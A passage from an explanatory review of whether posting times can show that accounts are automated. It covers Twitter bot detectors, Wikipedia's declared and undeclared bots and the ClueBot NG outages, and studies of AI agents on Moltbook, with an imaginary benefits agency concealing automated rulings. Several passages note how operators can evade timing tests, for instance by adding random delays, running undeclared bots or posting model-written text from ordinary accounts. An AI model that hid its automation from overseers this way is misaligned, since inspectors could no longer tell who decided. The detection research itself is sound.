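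Within these events, the average interval between posts and its standard deviation looked similar for bots and people. Mittal then trained a decision tree, a classifier that sorts accounts through a series of yes-or-no questions, on equal numbers of bots and people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With features such as the posting device and the share of posts with links, the classifier was right 85.10% of the time. When Mittal added timing features, accuracy fell to 66.54%.

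The drop after adding timing features probably means that they were mostly noise, which a decision tree trained on so few accounts can mistake for real patterns. Mittal suggests that long silences and favourite weekdays don't help because nobody who takes part in an event is dormant during it, and a disaster can strike on any day of the week. Choosing the most active accounts must also have removed most people who post infrequently.

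The annotators were told that bots post very frequently, so their labels rested partly on timing. This should have helped the timing features, which makes their failure more striking. Mittal did find differences of the kind Zhang and Paxson described when comparing a bot and a person over a full week of all their posts. The result is therefore evidence against relying on timing in short, unusual periods rather than in general. A benefits agency clearing a backlog after a flood would pose the same difficulty, because staff on overtime would publish rulings late at night and on Sundays.

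### Doubtful labels and false positives

Few studies had purchased bots to work with. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman labelled about 300 accounts by hand for each of six political events, judging by activity, content and profile. The labels mainly reflect what the accounts were doing in 2018, two or three years after some of the events, and an account could have changed hands in between.

Most of the 862 bots that Elmas and colleagues studied appear to have been ordinary people's accounts that someone took over and used for retweeting between March and August 2017. Thirty-three of the owners posted that they had been hacked. An earlier dataset listed 664 of these accounts as bots and 133 as human, and both labels could be right for different months. Elmas and colleagues conclude that researchers should say when an account was a bot. A finding that an agency automated its decisions would need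 a date for the same reason.

Critics have raised a more basic objection, that popular detectors mistake many real people for bots. Elmas and colleagues cite Gallwitz and Kreil (2021) for two such errors: the assumption that very active accounts must be bots, and Botometer's tendency to classify inactive accounts as bots. They credit Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) with pointing out that people who use Twitter mainly to amplify others risk being misclassified too. In Elmas and colleagues' own data, retweets made up at least 80% of posts for 86% of the purchased bots but only 9% of the human accounts. A rule based on that difference would work well in their sample, but they warn that across all of Twitter it would probably misclassify thousands of real users, because people far outnumber bots of this kind.

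Researchers who rely on detectors have a partial defence. Pozzana and Ferrara labelled as bots only the 5% of accounts with the highest Botometer scores and left 78,000 accounts in the middle unlabelled, because they considered it worse to call a person a bot than to miss one. They also cite Botometer's developers, who found that results did not change significantly when the cut-off varied between 0.4 and 0.6. This finding answers the complaint that the cut-off is arbitrary, but it doesn't help if the scores themselves are wrong. An inactive person wrongly given a score of 0.8 counts as a bot at every cut-off in that range.

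The dispute also doesn't settle how often timing tests are wrong. Timing is only one of Botometer's six categories of features, so Botometer's mistakes and successes don't show how well timing works by itself. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* uses timing only as an additional input, on the grounds that bots keep changing and increasingly resemble people.

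### What has changed since

Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, so outsiders can no longer repeat most of these studies cheaply, and the published results describe old bots. In 2014 Mittal described repetitive wording as classic bot behaviour, but bots can now use language models to phrase the same message differently every time. The timing of the posts need not change, because the same sort of scheduler can trigger them. Timing might therefore become more useful relative to text for detecting bots run by careless operators, though careful operators can still add heavy-tailed delays.

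Public blockchains are still open to outsiders, and Long and Huang used one to study wallets that launch tokens on Pump.fun. They grouped the wallets by how fast they launched tokens and by the text of the token descriptions, then compared the groups' timing. Entropy here measures how widely a wallet's launches are spread over the hours of the day. An even spread over all 24 hours gives the maximum, 4.58 bits.

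| Group | Launches per active day | Gap between launches | Entropy of launch hours | Launches at weekends | Observed age of wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Velocity Launchers | 29.0 | 5 minutes | 1.97 bits | 0% | 7 days |
| Template-Content Creators | 11.5 | 10 minutes | 2.36 bits | 10% | 22 days |
| Passive Launchers | 4.2 | 76 minutes | 2.94 bits | 20% | 41 days |
| Organic-Style Creators | 3.3 | 108 minutes | 2.98 bits | 21% | 62 days |

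The fastest group has the lowest entropy, the opposite of what automation running day and night would produce. Its score of 1.97 bits is what a wallet would get by spreading its launches evenly over about four hours of the day. The group's figure for weekend launches is zero, which probably describes the typical wallet, since it would be odd if none of the group's 187,421 tokens had appeared on a Saturday or Sunday. A test that looks for activity at night and on weekends would therefore rate these wallets as the most human, even though they are the most machine-like in speed.

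Much of this pattern could arise because the wallets were active so briefly. At the fastest group's typical pace, the study's minimum of fifteen launches takes about 72 minutes and spans at most three clock hours, which limits the entropy to 1.58 bits. A wallet that launched all its tokens on one randomly chosen day would have a five-in-seven chance of having no weekend launches, so the median weekend share for such wallets would be 0% even if their operators had no preference for weekdays.

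The observed ages are uncertain too. Long and Huang retrieved at most 100 transactions per wallet, and a busy wallet can reach that limit quickly, so it may look younger than it is. There is also no ground truth, so some of the fastest wallets may belong to people. A person with a good template might launch a token every five minutes for an hour or two. A program could also run around the clock by moving from one wallet to the next, and each wallet's record would show only a few busy hours.

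## What does Wikipedia add, where most bots are declared?

Researchers in most of the Twitter studies had to guess which accounts were bots, but people who run bots on Wikipedia usually declare them. On the English edition, a bot may edit articles only after the Bot Approvals Group, a standing committee of volunteers, has approved it for a specific task. Geiger and Halfaker describe this system in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017) and report that operators almost always give a bot its own account. On Wikidata, the database of facts that Wikipedia's language editions share, a new bot makes between 50 and 250 trial edits before other users comment and vote, according to the paper *Wikidata* (2018). An analyst can therefore compare an account's timing with what its operator declared, instead of with an annotator's impression.

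Wikipedia also publishes every change by people and bots on a public feed in real time. In *Bots vs. Wikipedians, Anons vs. Logged-Ins*, Steiner (2014) used the feed to monitor all 287 language editions and Wikidata at once, and counted 3,805,185 edits between 4 and 6 November 2013.

Some of these edits resemble official decisions more than tweets do. An editor who makes a revert restores an earlier version of a page, and in effect decides that someone else's edit should not stand. The logs record the time of both edits, so an analyst can compute how quickly the revert followed.

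### Slow bots and fast people

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) studied reverts in thirteen language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. When two people reverted each other repeatedly, the time between reverts was typically about two minutes, a day or a year. When two bots did, it was typically about a month. This is close to the opposite of what one might expect, which is that bots revert within seconds and people take longer.

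Tsvetkova and colleagues offer two reasons why bots can be slower than people to revert an edit. Many bots work through articles systematically and take a long time to return to a given page. Wikipedia's bot policy also usually requires a bot to wait ten seconds between edits, or five if it fights vandalism. People have no such limit, and they can use tools that alert them to changes in articles they choose. The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported a study in which the median time to correct vandalism was four minutes. It credited volunteers who watch the list of recent changes with removing the most blatant cases within seconds, although bots may have made some of those corrections. A person can recognize an obscenity at a glance, so a revert ten seconds after an edit is weak evidence of a bot, unlike an equally fast ruling on a disability claim.

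A bot that obeys the spacing rule leaves no intervals shorter than ten seconds, while a person fixing typos might leave several. A classifier trained on such data could identify bots by the absence of short intervals, but that absence reflects Wikipedia's policy, so the classifier would be of little use on a site with a different policy or none.

Addbot shows how much work a bot can do within the limit. In March 2013, it undid 146,614 contributions by other bots on the English edition in about twenty days, an average of one every twelve seconds, day and night. No single person could have kept this up, so a test based on hours and volume would correctly classify the account as automated.

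### Was anyone in conflict?

The same test would not show how much people were involved in Addbot's work. Until 2013, each article carried hidden links to its counterparts in other languages, and dozens of bots kept those links up to date. The links became redundant once Wikidata stored them centrally. Addbot's operator asked for permission to remove them on 14 February 2013, and members of the Bot Approvals Group discussed the request and approved it within two days. People chose the rule that the software then applied to each page. Each removal was still a delegated decision, because nobody considered whether that article should keep its links, but few people would call this a loss of human control.

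Geiger and Halfaker use Addbot to dispute a claim by Tsvetkova and colleagues that even well-meaning bots could fight for years. Tsvetkova's team had treated reverts between bots as disagreements, and by that measure Addbot's clean-up would count as the most aggressive attack by one bot on others ever recorded.

To test the claim more widely, Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016. They first measured how long each edit stood before another bot reverted it. If a bot undoes an edit after five minutes, the two programs may be working against each other, but after five years the rules are more likely to have changed. For articles, the median was 62 days across all seven editions, and the medians for individual editions ranged from 13 days in Japanese to 138 in English. They also counted how often the same two bots reverted each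 other on the same page. In English articles, the other bot did not respond to 93% of the reverts.

The clean-up of 2013, which falls outside the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, strongly affects these figures. That year accounts for about 41% of the reverts between bots in English articles. But the median time in the English edition was already 26 days in 2008, which doesn't look like two programs reverting each other in rapid succession. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought that most of the conflicting edits came from bots that maintained links between language editions, and that the conflicts had probably ended when Wikidata took over the job.

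Geiger and Halfaker could not find a general method for separating conflict from routine work using only the edits' metadata, such as their times and authors. They had to read cases to learn what each kind of bot was doing, then sort the rest by the short explanations that editors attach to their changes, checking random samples by hand. In an agency's records, the equivalent would be the reasons given for each ruling. Even someone who knows exactly which accounts are automated needs this kind of context to tell what an action meant from its timing.

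### Bots missing from the list

Knowledge of which accounts are automated is not perfect on Wikipedia either. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe bots as easy to identify because they use flagged and officially approved accounts. The flag is a technical setting that marks an account as a bot, and for years researchers simply treated every flagged account as a bot and every other account as a person. Geiger and Halfaker give several reasons why this misses bots:

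- Wikipedia's administrators often remove the flag when a bot retires, and the software kept no record of removals until November 2011.
- Some approved bots never receive the flag, because it hides their edits from the default list of recent changes and the approvers want people to see them.
- Many bots have names without "bot" in them, such as ArticleGrinder, so a search by name doesn't fill the gap. It would also pick up anyone called Abbott unless someone checked the results.

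Villamil Carrillo and Gandica removed bots by such a search, so some of their supposedly human daily curves may include programs.

Geiger and Halfaker found 2,529 bot accounts through current and former flags. They found another 3,993 in bot categories that volunteers maintain by hand, for a total of 6,522. The categories clearly contain many accounts that the flags do not, but the 61% they added is not the share of bots that flags miss, because the search for flags covered seven language editions and the categories came from 154.

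Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem when they studied nearly 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia. They combined four sources: current bot flags, former bot flags, a user-maintained list of unflagged bots, and the English category of bots. That category listed 2,164 bots, but they could retrieve account numbers for only 1,710 (79%). They acknowledge that their final list is probably incomplete. The missing accounts could matter out of proportion to their number, because bots make roughly 15% of all contributions to Wikipedia and a few bots make a very large share of those.

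A bot flag also describes a whole account, but a person and a program may share the work on a single edit. Wikipedia's software attaches tags to individual edits, and Ahamed, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of Wikipedia's special tags and their implications*, use these tags to describe a range between human and bot editing. For example, some tags mark edits made with Twinkle, a semi-automated tool. The user picks the case, and the software carries out the steps. The benefits agency could likewise mark each ruling to show whether software had drafted, checked or settled it, which would be more informative than declaring whether the whole office is automated. The marks would still be declarations, so somebody would have to verify them.

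Wikipedia's labels are more accurate because its bot operators have reason to be honest. Approval lets them run a bot openly, and an undeclared bot risks being blocked. An institution that has promised not to delegate decisions has the opposite incentive, since an honest declaration would reveal that it had broken its promise. Wikipedia may now be developing a similar problem. According to Reeves and colleagues, the editors of the English edition decided in March 2026 to block content written by large language models. Someone can still paste a model's text into an article from an ordinary account at an ordinary hour, leaving neither a bot flag nor unusual timing.

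### Finding the undeclared bots

If declared bots behave differently from people, an analyst can learn the difference and use it to search for undeclared bots among the accounts labelled human. Hall, Terveen and Halfaker (2018) tried this in *Bot detection in Wikidata using behavioral and other informal cues*. Wikidata needs such a tool more than most sites because bots make most of its edits (Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). Even one undeclared bot can add many edits to the apparent human total.

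Hall and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize bots from how accounts behave and other informal signs of automation, without relying on the official bot flag. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the measure Pozzana and Ferrara also reported for their Twitter classifiers, was 0.985. Its area under the precision-recall curve was lower, at 0.845. Precision is the share of cases classified as bots that really are bots, and recall is the share of bots that the classifier catches. The area under this curve summarizes how well precision holds up as recall increases.

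The two measures can differ because bots may be rare among the cases examined. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 editing sessions belong to bots, and that a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the 9,900 human sessions. It would then flag 99 human sessions, so more than half of the flagged sessions would belong to people. The second measure reflects this problem much more than the first, so an inspector who plans to investigate every flagged case should care more about the second.

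As with the Twitter systems that mixed timing with other clues, these scores don't show how well timing works alone. Some of the clues may also be unavailable outside Wikipedia. An agency's public rulings, for instance, may reveal little about the tools its staff used.

Incomplete labels also make the scores harder to interpret. If a test set labels an undeclared bot as human, a classifier that correctly identifies the bot is marked wrong, so the true accuracy could be higher than reported. But accuracy could be lower for the bots that matter most, those whose operators want to hide them, because a classifier can learn only from identified bots and these operators may choose different timing.

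A check on cases outside the labelled data is therefore valuable. Hall and colleagues also examined sessions by "anonymous" contributors, who edit without logging in, and judged that the classifier did well on them. They conclude that undeclared bots can sometimes significantly distort researchers' findings about human behaviour.

Research based only on declared bots misses undeclared ones. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing on Wikipedia, notes that an earlier classification of bots into nine types covered only those labelled as bots. A government that studied only the systems its agencies had declared would likewise miss any they had not.

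### When ClueBot NG stopped

Labels and classifiers can establish that a program acts, but not how much anyone relies on it. ClueBot NG, one of the most prolific bots for removing vandalism on the English Wikipedia, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these accidental outages to study how much Wikipedia relied on the bot. They treated them as natural experiments, which are events that change one factor much as an experimenter would.

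They compared how quickly Wikipedia's editors and bots reverted edits when ClueBot NG was running and when it was down. Without it, the overall time to revert almost doubled. A significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted at the time. Other bots, people using semi-automated tools and people working by hand eventually reverted the ones that had been missed, but much more slowly than ClueBot NG would have.

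The doubling could have happened without anyone slowing down. Suppose a bot removes half of all vandalism within seconds, while people remove the other half after ten minutes on average. The overall average is about five minutes. If the bot stops and people handle everything at their usual pace, the average rises to ten. In reality, people may also have been slower because they had more to do.

Wikipedia thus depended on ClueBot NG for speed more than for the final result. Readers saw more vandalism in the meantime, but volunteers eventually removed it. This matters for the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people lose influence when institutions can run without their labour. In 2011, Wikipedia still had people who knew how to remove vandalism and were willing to. An office that had dismissed its case officers years earlier would have nobody to take over, and its unfinished cases might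 pile up until the software returned.

Using four outages makes the design stronger, because a single outage might have coincided with a school holiday or some other change in the amount of vandalism, and all four are less likely to have done so. The outages also show what happens without ClueBot NG, which cannot be learned from the bot's timestamps or the number of edits it reverted.

ClueBot NG edited under its own name, so Geiger and Halfaker, like anyone else, could see when it stopped editing and who took over its work. Outsiders often lack this advantage. The benefits agency publishes everything under one name, so if its rulings stopped for a day, an outsider could not tell whether the software that decides claims had failed or only the program that posts the rulings. Attempts to learn from outages of commercial AI services would face the same ambiguity.

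### Judging the edits instead of the editor

English Wikipedia's bot policy has a rule on "bot-like editing" for when editors must deal with a flood of bad edits before anyone knows what produced them. It covers fast or large-scale edits that go against community consensus or contain errors an attentive person would not make. In a dispute about such edits, it doesn't matter whether they came from a bot, a person using a script or a person working unaided.

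An account might correct the spelling on 600 pages in an hour and also "correct" old spellings inside quotations and book titles, while its owner insists on having made every change by hand. Under the rule, the other editors do not have to refute this. They can point to the damaged quotations and to the timestamps, which show an average of six seconds per page. Nobody can check a page for quotations in six seconds, so the timestamps are good evidence of a lack of attention even if the owner is telling the truth. The calculation about the benefits agency's twenty case officers works the same way.

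Wikipedia also regulates declared bots largely by their conduct. As Geiger and Halfaker explain, any administrator can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. Operators must respond to complaints, and the Bot Approvals Group can withdraw approval from those who don't. The most controversial disputes can go to the Arbitration Committee, which handles conflicts that editors can't settle among themselves. When a developer on the German edition extended a bot beyond its approved task, the resulting controversy was about what the bot did, since everyone already knew it was a bot.

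Judging conduct avoids most of the difficulties of timing tests. It doesn't require ground truth about who was at the keyboard, or risk calling a real person a bot. A person who approves a script's suggestions without reading them can't escape responsibility by showing that they clicked the mouse. Random delays don't help either, because the errors remain. An operator could slow the program down to avoid attention, but then it would do less damage per hour and other editors would have more time to notice.

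The rule works on Wikipedia because anyone can open an article and see whether an edit damaged it. A disability ruling rests on a medical file that outsiders aren't allowed to read, so they may never learn that the ruling was wrong. Claimants could appeal, and many successful appeals would suggest a problem, but successful appeals would come months later and only from people able to pursue them.

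A more serious loss is that the rule doesn't restrict harmless automation. A bot that edits accurately and at a moderate pace gives nobody grounds for complaint, even if no person ever looks at its work. That suits an encyclopedia, where the quality of the articles matters most. It works much less well as a limit on delegation, because the replacements that worry Kulveit and colleagues are those that make an institution work better. If an agency's software decided every claim correctly, the agency would comply with a rule against careless decisions even though it broke a rule requiring people to decide.

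A government could try to close this gap by regulating signatures instead, for example by requiring an official to sign every ruling and limiting each official to thirty a day. An inspector could check this from the signatures and dates, without knowing what happened in the office. At 5,040 rulings a week, the imaginary agency would need at least 34 officials working five days each, so its twenty officials would break the limit. But the agency could comply by hiring fourteen more people and having all of them sign whatever the software drafted.

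## Does timing separate AI agents acting alone from agents steered by people?

Researchers who look for bots on Twitter or Wikipedia want to know whether a person or a program acted. On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, only programs are supposed to post, so the question is whether a person told them to. The benefits agency presents a similar problem, since an outsider may know that software publishes every ruling without knowing whether an official made the decision.

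### Moltbook and the heartbeat

Moltbook resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. Its members are AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose and carry out actions. Most run on OpenClaw, a free framework that people install on their own computers. The owner can describe the agent's personality in a text file and tell the agent to join Moltbook. A scheduler called the heartbeat then wakes the agent at intervals. Each time, the agent looks at recent posts, decides whether to write anything, and goes dormant again. It can also wake between heartbeats, for example when another agent mentions it.

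Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion based on crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives reasons to doubt the view of many observers that this was a sign of AI systems developing a society of their own. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed to have. A security flaw let people post as any agent. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studied the first three days, called the question of who had written what "fundamentally ambiguous".

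An owner can influence an agent by writing its personality file, telling it to post something immediately, or posting through its account. The personality file affects what the agent writes, but not necessarily when. Only the other two would disturb the agent's schedule, and Li tried to detect them by measuring that disturbance.

### Li's timing classes

Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first fourteen days and computed the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between each account's posts. Li excluded comments because agents often write them in reaction to others. The test covered the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, which left out 46,094 accounts, or 82% of the total.

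| CoV | Accounts | Share | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts acted autonomously and people influenced 54.8%. Memoryless timing has a CoV of 1 on average, or a burstiness of 0, so Li in effect treats any timing more uneven than chance as a sign of a person. Bot detection had long used regular timing as evidence of a program. Li makes the further claim that irregular timing is evidence of a person, and the paper's main conclusions depend on it.

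One of these conclusions concerns the posts that made Moltbook famous. Li looked for the first account to raise each of six popular themes and could classify four of those accounts by timing. Three were irregular and one fell in the unclear range. Li stresses that none of the four was clearly autonomous, but few accounts overall were. By this reference's calculation, four accounts drawn at random from the 9,838 would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time.

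Li also checked whether the timing classes agreed with other signs of human involvement. Li scored posts for promotional language, phrases reporting that a task was complete, and exaggerated talk about being an AI, and separately sorted the owners' Twitter accounts by follower count and type of username. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both.

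Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of an agent's behaviour. That is possible, since an owner could have an agent post advertisements on a strict schedule. But one would also expect this result if the timing classes had little to do with human involvement.

There is some evidence that timing does separate the two. When Li grouped posts by meaning, irregular accounts were concentrated in the groups with promotion and spam, while regular accounts were spread more evenly over technical, philosophical and social topics. Li regards this as independent support for the timing classes. However, one of the groups consists of 118 identical posts from very irregular accounts, promising upvotes in exchange for upvotes, and a script could easily produce such posts. A person presumably wrote the script, but a person also set up every agent that runs on a heartbeat,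 so human setup doesn't distinguish the scripted accounts from the autonomous ones.

### The shutdown as a test

Content and ownership don't support the timing classes, so Li relies mainly on a natural experiment. A security breach forced Moltbook offline, for 44 hours by Li's account. The operators reset every agent's login before the site reopened on 3 February. If the timing classes are right, autonomous and human-influenced accounts should have returned differently. They did, but Li describes the difference in two incompatible ways.

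In one passage, irregular accounts return first, making up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. Li explains that regular agents had to wait until their owners noticed the outage and logged them in again. In another passage, regular accounts rise from 9.2% of active accounts around the time of the shutdown to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. This time Li explains that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before people came back.

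Both sets of percentages could be correct, because one covers six hours and the other several days. But the explanations contradict each other about whether a regular agent needed its owner to log it in. If the classification counts as confirmed whichever group returns first, the shutdown can't test it. Li also doesn't explain why irregular accounts make up 36.9% of the total in this comparison but 54.8% in the main results.

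The shutdown may have made some accounts look irregular. An account that posted both before and after it has a long gap in its record, whoever controls it, while an account that joined afterwards has no such gap. In the Methods section, Li describes dropping intervals shorter than one second but does not mention removing the interval that spans the shutdown. If that interval stayed in, accounts that came back in the first six hours would tend to count as human-influenced simply because the site had locked them out.

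A single shutdown can cause a perfectly regular agent to be classified as human-influenced. The figures here are this reference's own calculations. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for fourteen days, except during a 44-hour shutdown. Its record has 73 intervals of four hours and one of 44. The mean is 4.54 hours and the standard deviation is 4.62, so the CoV is about 1.02 and the agent counts as human-influenced. Without the long interval, its CoV would be 0. An agent that posted every thirty minutes would have a CoV of about 3.1, because the same gap is longer relative to its usual interval.

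The length of the shutdown is also uncertain. Li dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. With a gap of that length, the four-hour agent would score about 1.56. A start one day later would give 43 hours and 50 minutes, so the start date may be a mistake. Yet Li counts 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline with either start date. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, also report a spike in activity that day. If part of the site was still working, some accounts may have no gap. Li wrote the paper in less than three weeks, with extensive use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

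None of this explains the rise from 9.2% to 47.9%, which Li measured over windows of about three days. The rise could reflect a real difference between agents acting alone and agents under human direction, but a newly enforced minimum time between posts would also make intervals more even. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents' behaviour changed immediately when Moltbook imposed hard constraints such as a rate limit, though it is unclear whether such a limit took effect at the restart.

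### Five posts are too few

This reference's calculations suggest that five posts, which give four intervals, are too few for a stable CoV, although Li describes them as enough. If an account's posts have memoryless timing, its CoV over a very long record would be 1, but after only five posts, chance can put the account in any of the three broad classes.

| Class | Sample standard deviation | Population standard deviation |
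|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (CoV below 0.5) | 13% | 20% |
| Unclear (0.5 to 1.0) | 59% | 65% |
| Human-influenced (above 1.0) | 28% | 15% |

The two columns differ because the sample standard deviation divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of intervals, while the population version divides it by the full number. The choice matters much more with four intervals than with a hundred. Li does not say which version the study used.

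If timing is memoryless, every way of dividing the total time into four intervals is equally likely. Each division can be drawn as a point in a tetrahedron, with four equal intervals at the centre. The divisions with a CoV below 0.5 form a ball around the centre. This ball fills 13% or 20% of the tetrahedron, depending on which standard deviation is used, and that share is the probability of a CoV below 0.5.

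Li classified 15.3% of accounts as autonomous, which lies between those two figures. If every account had posted exactly five times with memoryless timing, about that many would have looked autonomous by chance. But many accounts posted more often, which makes a chance result less likely. With ten intervals, the probability of a CoV below 0.5 is at most about 2%. Li does not report how many of the 9,838 accounts were close to the minimum, so the published figures don't show how much of the 15.3% is due to chance.

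Other results suggest that short records did matter. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, some accounts that had looked regular no longer did, which lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points. New accounts raised it by almost as much. Of 629 accounts Li first classified as autonomous, 474 never posted again.

### Why an agent acting alone can look irregular

A longer record doesn't solve everything, because a regular heartbeat need not produce regular posts. The heartbeat determines when an agent wakes, but the agent then decides whether to post. Suppose it wakes at fixed intervals and posts with the same probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then averages 1/p, and its standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives this reference's own formula for such an agent:

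CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts every time it wakes scores 0, and one that posts half the time scores 0.71. To score below 0.5 and count as autonomous, an agent must post more than three quarters of the times it wakes. A more selective agent would not qualify, even if its owner never intervened after the first day. In this simple model its CoV stays below 1 over a long record, so it would fall in the unclear range. But if its likelihood of posting also varied from day to day, or if its owner's computer were off at night, its CoV could easily exceed 1. The program described earlier that posts hourly during office hours, with a CoV of 2.7, would count as strongly human-influenced.

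Sources also disagree about the length of the heartbeat. Li says that Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, OpenClaw's heartbeat fires every thirty minutes by default, and the instructions were to check Moltbook whenever thirty minutes had passed. They found six changes to the instructions between 27 January and 9 March, so the two descriptions might apply to different dates.

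This matters less for the regular accounts, because a steady thirty-minute schedule has the same CoV as a steady four-hour one. But an agent that wakes 48 times a day has many more chances to stay silent. If it posts five times a day, about the median for Li's human-influenced accounts, then p is about 0.1 and the formula gives a CoV of 0.95.

The regular accounts don't fit the four-hour heartbeat well either. Their median was 11.3 posts a day, whereas an agent that woke every four hours and posted once each time would post six times a day. Some of them may have been simple scripts that posted about every two hours. In that case, low CoV would have identified a scheduler, as it does on Twitter, rather than an AI agent that chose what to do.

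### The busiest agents

Zerhoudi and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. They collected about 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over forty days, then examined the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end. Ninety-nine had a CoV of 0.7 or higher, which the researchers classified as irregular. One agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Across all 100 agents, 26% of intervals were shorter than a second. The agents acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, a pattern the researchers attribute to programs that send actions in batches.

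These results don't directly contradict Li's classification, because Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts with comments, which Li deliberately left out, used a lower threshold for irregularity, and chose the most prolific agents, which are the most likely to work in rapid bursts. But their results refute the general idea that irregular timing comes from people, since no person can write a comment in 0.012 seconds or write tens of thousands at that rate.

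The speed shows that software submitted the actions, but not that it did so without human direction. Li describes four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script, but concedes that the unusual variety of the comments counts against a single operator. If Li is right, a script did all the posting, for a purpose set entirely by a person.

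### Regular and irregular timing are unequal evidence

The philosopher Holly Lewis (2026), replying directly to Li in *Autoreflection*, agrees that timing can reveal automation across a whole population of agents, since hardly anyone would post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. But Lewis writes that "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential," because an agent can depart from its schedule for many reasons that involve no steering. For example, another agent may mention it, the site may reject a post that the software retries later, the owner may close the laptop, or the money for the language model may run out.

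As an illustration, if 90% of accounts under human direction had irregular timing, and 60% of accounts acting alone did too, irregular timing would multiply the odds of human direction by only 1.5 (the likelihood ratio). If one in ten agents acting alone posted exactly on the half-hour for a week, but only one in a thousand accounts under human direction did, that pattern would multiply the odds that an agent acts alone by 100. Nobody knows the real figures, because no study of Moltbook has ground truth about which agents people were steering.

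Regular timing is stronger evidence than irregular timing, but it requires a long record, because five evenly spaced posts can easily occur by chance. It also shows only what triggered the posts, not who chose their content. Li acknowledges that an owner could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts at regular intervals.

Lewis looks for automation in very short gaps instead, using timestamps precise to a fraction of a second. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven calendar days, and 19% of the gaps between them were under a second. Two of its comments, of 704 and 763 characters, were less than a thousandth of a second apart. For an agent called Ronin, 34 of 521 gaps were under a second. Both accounts were clearly automated, even though their timing was irregular, with longer pauses among the very short gaps.

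Here too, the gap between two comments shows only how software submitted them, since a person could have requested both an hour earlier. The volume of comments is better evidence against close supervision, because eudaemon_0 averaged one every two and a half minutes, day and night. An owner could have directed its general interests but could hardly have considered each comment.

The two approaches may disagree about the same account. Li traces talk of consciousness on Moltbook to a post of 28 January about "error correction" in several fields. The account that posted it had irregular timing, and Li considers the text consistent with careful human composition. Lewis discusses an agent called Dominus, whose early post "Error Correction is Everywhere" is probably the same one. Lewis treats Dominus as a machine because, on the night of 28 January, it published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds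 after its previous one.

Both could be partly right, since the owner might have asked for the famous post and left the agent to write its own comments. Lewis says the timing of another early post by Dominus, which asks whether the agent experiences anything, doesn't prove automation. Timing tests measure an account's activity over days or weeks, but the dispute is often about a single post. An inspector who wants to know whether an official weighed one claim would face the same difficulty.

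### When the right labels are unknown

Some researchers need to separate autonomous agents from human-controlled ones only so that the difference doesn't distort another result. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents resemble their owners. The researchers matched 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared 43 features of the writing of each pair, such as topics, mood and sentence length. For 37 of the features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher, though the correlations were small.

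Some owners might have been secretly writing their agents' posts, which would explain the resemblance, so Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis without the accounts that looked most human. One filter removed 942 agents that met at least three of four timing criteria, including little overnight activity and very long inactive periods. Another removed the 2,142 agents with a CoV above 1.0. Of the 37 features, 36 still showed a significant resemblance after the first filter and 32 after the second.

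The researchers accept that nobody can observe the true boundary between autonomous and human-controlled accounts, so they also used 18 indicators of daily rhythm, posting volume, regularity of intervals, consistency of content, and the response posts received. For each indicator, they split the agents at the median and analysed the two halves separately. In each of the 36 resulting groups, 26 to 36 of the 43 features showed a significant resemblance.

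Luo and colleagues use timing more cautiously than Li does. They only have to show that their conclusion holds for both regular and irregular accounts, so they don't have to decide whether the irregular ones belong to people. The method fails if none of the indicators separates accounts that belong to people from those that don't, because every group would then contain a similar mixture.

That is a real danger here because the median agent had written only two posts. Two posts give only one interval, which has no spread, so a CoV filter can't usefully assess at least half of the agents. The data also cover only the first week. Luo and colleagues collected them on 2 February, another sign that Moltbook was not completely offline that day.

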